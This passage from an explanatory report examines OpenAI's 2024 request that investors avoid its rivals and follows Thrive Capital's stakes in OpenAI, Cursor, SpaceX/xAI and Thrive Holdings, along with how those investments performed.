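Investors that waited a year before going against OpenAI's request also made less. One that invested at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, as Altimeter did, would have made about 6.5 times its money by the listing fourteen months later, after the same adjustment. That is roughly a third of what the March investors made.

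Nobody knew in October 2024 how fast Anthropic would grow. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. If it had stumbled, complying with OpenAI's request would have cost investors nothing and might have saved some of them a loss. That uncertainty is why a large fund would want to own both companies, and why a promise to stay out of one was worth much more than it may have seemed when OpenAI asked for it.

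Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. OpenAI can still withhold confidential information from an investor with close ties to Anthropic, but it can no longer do much to stop its shareholders from owning the stock.

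## What did the request mean for Thrive Capital?

Thrive Capital led the October 2024 round, and its later behaviour fit the request better than that of any other large investor in the round. It kept adding to its OpenAI stake and did not invest in Anthropic. But it had reasons for both before OpenAI asked, and it still ended up owning a small part of xAI.

### Thrive's stake in OpenAI

Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's firm, makes a few very large investments. It puts most of the money in each fund into 10 to 15 companies, according to Today in the Markets' *Thrive Capital*, a repost of a Financial Times profile from November 2024.

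Thrive first bought $130 million of OpenAI shares at a $29 billion valuation. *The New World* (Stern, 2025), a long, admiring profile of Kushner, dates the offer to spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, and says OpenAI received no other offer. A Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the investment to January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Both dates may be right if the deal took months to close.

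In August 2023 Thrive agreed to buy $400 million of the shares that OpenAI's employees were selling in a $500 million tender offer. Thrive had committed about $700 million to OpenAI by the time the board dismissed Altman, before the sale closed. Kushner worked to bring Altman back. Stern considers the tender Thrive's main source of leverage, because employees stood to lose a large payout if it collapsed. The tender eventually went ahead at an $86 billion valuation.

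Thrive then put more than $1 billion into the October 2024 round. According to Today in the Markets, over half came from its own funds and the rest from partners. Thrive has raised such money for OpenAI through special purpose vehicles, so other institutions carried part of the risk. Its press page, Thrive Capital (2025), lists a September 2024 headline about Thrive raising $391.3 million, "possibly for OpenAI deal", which would be consistent with partners supplying part of the investment. Thrive also received preferred shares, whose holders get paid first if OpenAI is sold or liquidated.

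The exact amount Thrive invested is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reported $1.3 billion for this round alone, while Royle (2024), in *Joshua Kushner*, puts Thrive's total investment in OpenAI at about $1.3 billion. Royle's total looks too low, because Stern's $700 million and the October investment add up to at least $1.7 billion. It probably leaves out the employee shares.

### The option to invest another $1 billion

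According to Xu's *OpenAI offers Thrive Capital exclusive sweetener in latest funding round*, only Thrive received an option to buy more shares at the October 2024 valuation if OpenAI met its revenue target. The option ran to the end of 2025 according to the Financial Times profile, or to January 2026 according to Stern's profile.

Such an option is valuable because the holder can wait and see. If the company's valuation falls, the holder does nothing, and if it rises, the holder buys at the old price. In its next round, OpenAI's valuation before the new money was $260 billion. At the October 2024 price, $1 billion would have bought shares worth roughly $1.66 billion:

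$1 billion × 260 / 157 ≈ $1.66 billion

The Information first reported that Thrive had used the option in that round, then corrected the report. Thrive still had the option but had invested on the same terms as everyone else, according to a person close to the fundraising. Thrive may have waited because the option had months left to run, and an investor who expects the price to keep rising loses little by waiting. It is unclear whether Thrive ever used it.

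None of these accounts links the option to a promise to avoid rivals. Xu presents it as an extra incentive for an investor putting in more than $1 billion, and the revenue target had nothing to do with competitors. OpenAI might also have wanted to reward Thrive for supporting Altman in 2023. Still, the two sides negotiated the option at about the time OpenAI was asking investors for exclusivity, so an unwritten understanding is possible, though there is no evidence of one.

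### Did the request change Thrive's behaviour?

Kushner describes not investing in rival companies as his firm's own rule. For WIRED's June 2026 article *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*, Thrive pointed to a year-old post in which he wrote, "Call us old school … but we are serial monogamists." He told Bloomberg in February 2026 that Thrive picks a team and plays for it, "ride or die".

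He made both statements after the request, so they can't show that the rule came first. Thrive's investment record is better evidence. The PitchBook data that WIRED used show no Thrive stake in Anthropic, although Anthropic had raised billions before October 2024. The data have gaps (WIRED noticed that they omitted Amazon from OpenAI's investors), but on this point they match Thrive's own account.

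Six weeks after the request became public, Kushner told a Fortune conference that he expected "multiple winners" in AI, and Royle quotes him expressing "deep respect for Google and Meta and xAI". An investor who expects several winners would normally want stakes in more than one. Kushner may have valued his relationship with OpenAI more than diversifying, or he may have thought OpenAI was the best of them.

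OpenAI could have been involved in the rule from the beginning. In October 2022, Altman was already discussing a "soft promise" from new investors. If Stern and Bloomberg are both right about the dates, Thrive was then a new investor whose deal had not closed. Nothing shows that OpenAI asked Thrive for the promise. If Thrive had made the only offer that spring, OpenAI was in a weak position to demand such a promise, unless its prospects had improved greatly by October.

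The request of October 2024 may not have applied to Thrive anyway, since Reuters reported an exemption for past investors.

Thrive's other AI investments look much the same before and after the request. It already backed Databricks, a data company, and Cursor, a coding tool, and later bought more of both. In March 2025 it anchored a $600 million round for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Isomorphic does not compete with ChatGPT, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also runs Google DeepMind, which does. Hassabis told Stern that Thrive tends to find a leader in an area and back that leader "to the hilt". In practice, Kushner's rule seems to be that Thrive backs one company in each field and decides for itself where a field ends.

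### How Thrive came to own part of xAI

Thrive first bought shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, at a $38 billion valuation, and bought more in late 2022 and 2023. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, according to PitchBook (2026). The merger gave every SpaceX shareholder a small stake in a company on OpenAI's list. A minor shareholder can't normally stop such a merger, and Thrive couldn't simply sell its shares on an exchange because SpaceX was still private. xAI was suing OpenAI over the request at the time, so the merger also gave Thrive, one of OpenAI's most loyal investors, a stake in the plaintiff.

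Thrive's investment in Cursor brought it many more SpaceX shares. OpenAI's start-up fund led Cursor's first $8 million round in October 2023, and OpenAI and Thrive both took part in the next one in August 2024, according to the newsletter MTS Live's *8/14*. At the time, Cursor relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thrive went on to lead or co-lead rounds at valuations of $2.6 billion, $9.9 billion and $29.3 billion, according to The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor*. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Cursor became competitors, as OpenAI launched Codex, its own coding agent, and Cursor released its own model in October 2025.

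By April 2026 Thrive was Cursor's second-largest outside shareholder, with roughly 7 percent, according to The Star's *Andreessen, Thrive set for SpaceX windfall* (2026). SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, paying Cursor's shareholders in SpaceX stock instead of cash (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*), and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the deal was complete. At that price, Thrive's 7 percent comes to about $4.2 billion, the same figure the newsletter Newcomer gives, citing Forbes.

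Other firms have had similar surprises. Madrona ended up with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic because each bought a start-up that Madrona had invested in. Thrive's case is a little different, since a shareholder of its size presumably had some say in Cursor's sale, though few investors would turn down a $60 billion price because they disliked the buyer.

Thrive seems to have kept most of the shares, at least until the autumn. Large US investment managers must report their holdings of listed stocks every quarter. SentiSense's *Thrive Capital Management*, which compiles these filings, shows that Thrive held 46.9 million SpaceX shares on 30 September 2026. They were worth $7.1 billion, or 94 percent of its reported holdings. Equibles' *Thrive Capital Management, LLC* shows that on 30 June, before the Cursor deal closed, Thrive held $3.2 billion in a single aerospace and defence company,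 evidently SpaceX. The increase of $3.9 billion is close to what Thrive was due for its Cursor stake.

Thrive may not have been free to sell its SpaceX shares. *Thrive Capital Finds its Lane as a New Kind of Venture Investor* (Renbarger, Newcomer and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Thrive's stake had lost a good deal of value since June and was still partly locked up. A lock-up bars early shareholders from selling for a set period after a company lists its shares. So the September figure doesn't prove that Thrive wanted to own part of xAI, and Thrive may have sold some shares since.

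### Would these stakes count as passive?

Thrive's SpaceX stake is almost certainly not the kind of non-passive investment that would end an investor's access to confidential information under Altman's declaration. In June, SpaceX had a market value of $2.64 trillion at just over $200 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares. Thrive's 46.9 million would be less than half a percent of the company. Such a small stake in a listed company gives Thrive little influence and no automatic right to inside information. Thrive also bought its original SpaceX shares years before the merger with xAI, and it seems to have received most of the rest in exchange for its Cursor stake.

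Cursor is a harder case. A firm that owns 7 percent of a private company and has led several of its rounds usually gets confidential information and some influence. By late 2025, Thrive's holding looked very much like a non-passive stake in a competitor. But Cursor was not on the list of five, and OpenAI had invested in it too, so OpenAI could hardly complain that Thrive had done the same. After the sale, OpenAI said it would end access to its models through Cursor on 12 November 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Cuts Cursor Off from its Models*.

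Thrive has also chosen to invest in Amazon, which owns a large stake in Anthropic and close to 5 percent of OpenAI. In August 2026, Thrive disclosed about $215 million of Amazon shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *Joshua Kushner's Thrive Capital Discloses $215 Million Amazon Stake*). That is less than 0.01 percent of Amazon, and buying existing shares on the stock market gives Anthropic no money, so OpenAI seems to have little reason to object.

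### OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings

In December 2025, OpenAI in turn took a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company that Thrive had set up that year to buy firms in fields such as accounting and IT services and improve them with AI. OpenAI also agreed to place teams inside those firms. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) points to the usual worry about such arrangements. Thrive owns part of OpenAI, so if the Thrive Holdings firms become OpenAI's customers, some of OpenAI's sales will come from a business that its own investor controls.

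The deal gives Thrive a practical reason to avoid funding OpenAI's rivals, whether or not it ever promised to do so. If it funded Anthropic now, it would risk upsetting OpenAI, whose staff work inside Thrive's own businesses.

Thrive does not seem to expect the same exclusivity from its own investors. In August 2026 Thrive Holdings raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from SoftBank, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter. Altimeter had helped lead Anthropic's funding round that May. Hornstein, in *SoftBank, Altimeter, D1 to Invest in Thrive Holdings' $2 Billion Financing*, described the investors as some of the biggest backers of OpenAI and its rivals.

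### What Thrive gained and gave up

Thrive's closeness to OpenAI has brought it large allocations, the option and Altman's public support. The Information reported that in August 2024, after Thrive raised $5 billion for new funds, Altman wrote that among the investors he had worked with there was "noone i'd recommend more highly than josh". Such praise helps a venture firm get into other deals.

But Altman wrote this about two months before the request became public, and Thrive had already led the employee tender. Thrive seems to have earned his trust mainly by investing early and supporting him when the board dismissed him. Not investing in Anthropic probably helped it keep that trust.

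The obvious drawback for Thrive is a more concentrated portfolio. According to Today in the Markets, one large institution declined to invest in Thrive's recent funds because it could not see how stakes like the one in OpenAI would produce the returns it expects from venture capital. Vince Hankes, the partner who led the OpenAI investment, replied to such worries that "diversification is for people that don't know what they're doing".

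So far the results favour Hankes, at least on paper. Thrive's first formal letter to investors, in August 2026, valued its 2022 funds at 10.5 times the money invested, before fees. But Renbarger and colleagues pointed out that Thrive's 2016 fund is the most recent to have returned meaningful cash. The Next Web's *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* reported that Thrive was selling part of its OpenAI stake, which lets it reduce the risk without backing a rival.

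Thrive also gave up the chance to own Anthropic, whose shares have risen much faster than OpenAI's since early 2025. This matters less for the $130 million Thrive first invested in OpenAI, at a $29 billion valuation. OpenAI's valuation has since risen about 43-fold, to $1.25 trillion. Even if new shares had halved Thrive's percentage stake, that investment would have grown more than 20-fold, slightly more than the roughly 18-fold estimated for Anthropic's March 2025 investors. But Thrive invested far more in OpenAI in October 2024, and that money has grown at most eightfold.

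Thrive's investment in Cursor made up for some of this. The AI Corner estimated that a $60 billion sale would return about 19 times what Thrive had invested at the $2.6 billion valuation, though Thrive received SpaceX shares whose price has since changed. That return is about as good as the one from Anthropic's March 2025 round. But Anthropic could have taken a billion-dollar investment without giving up a large stake, which Cursor couldn't have done at a $2.6 billion valuation.
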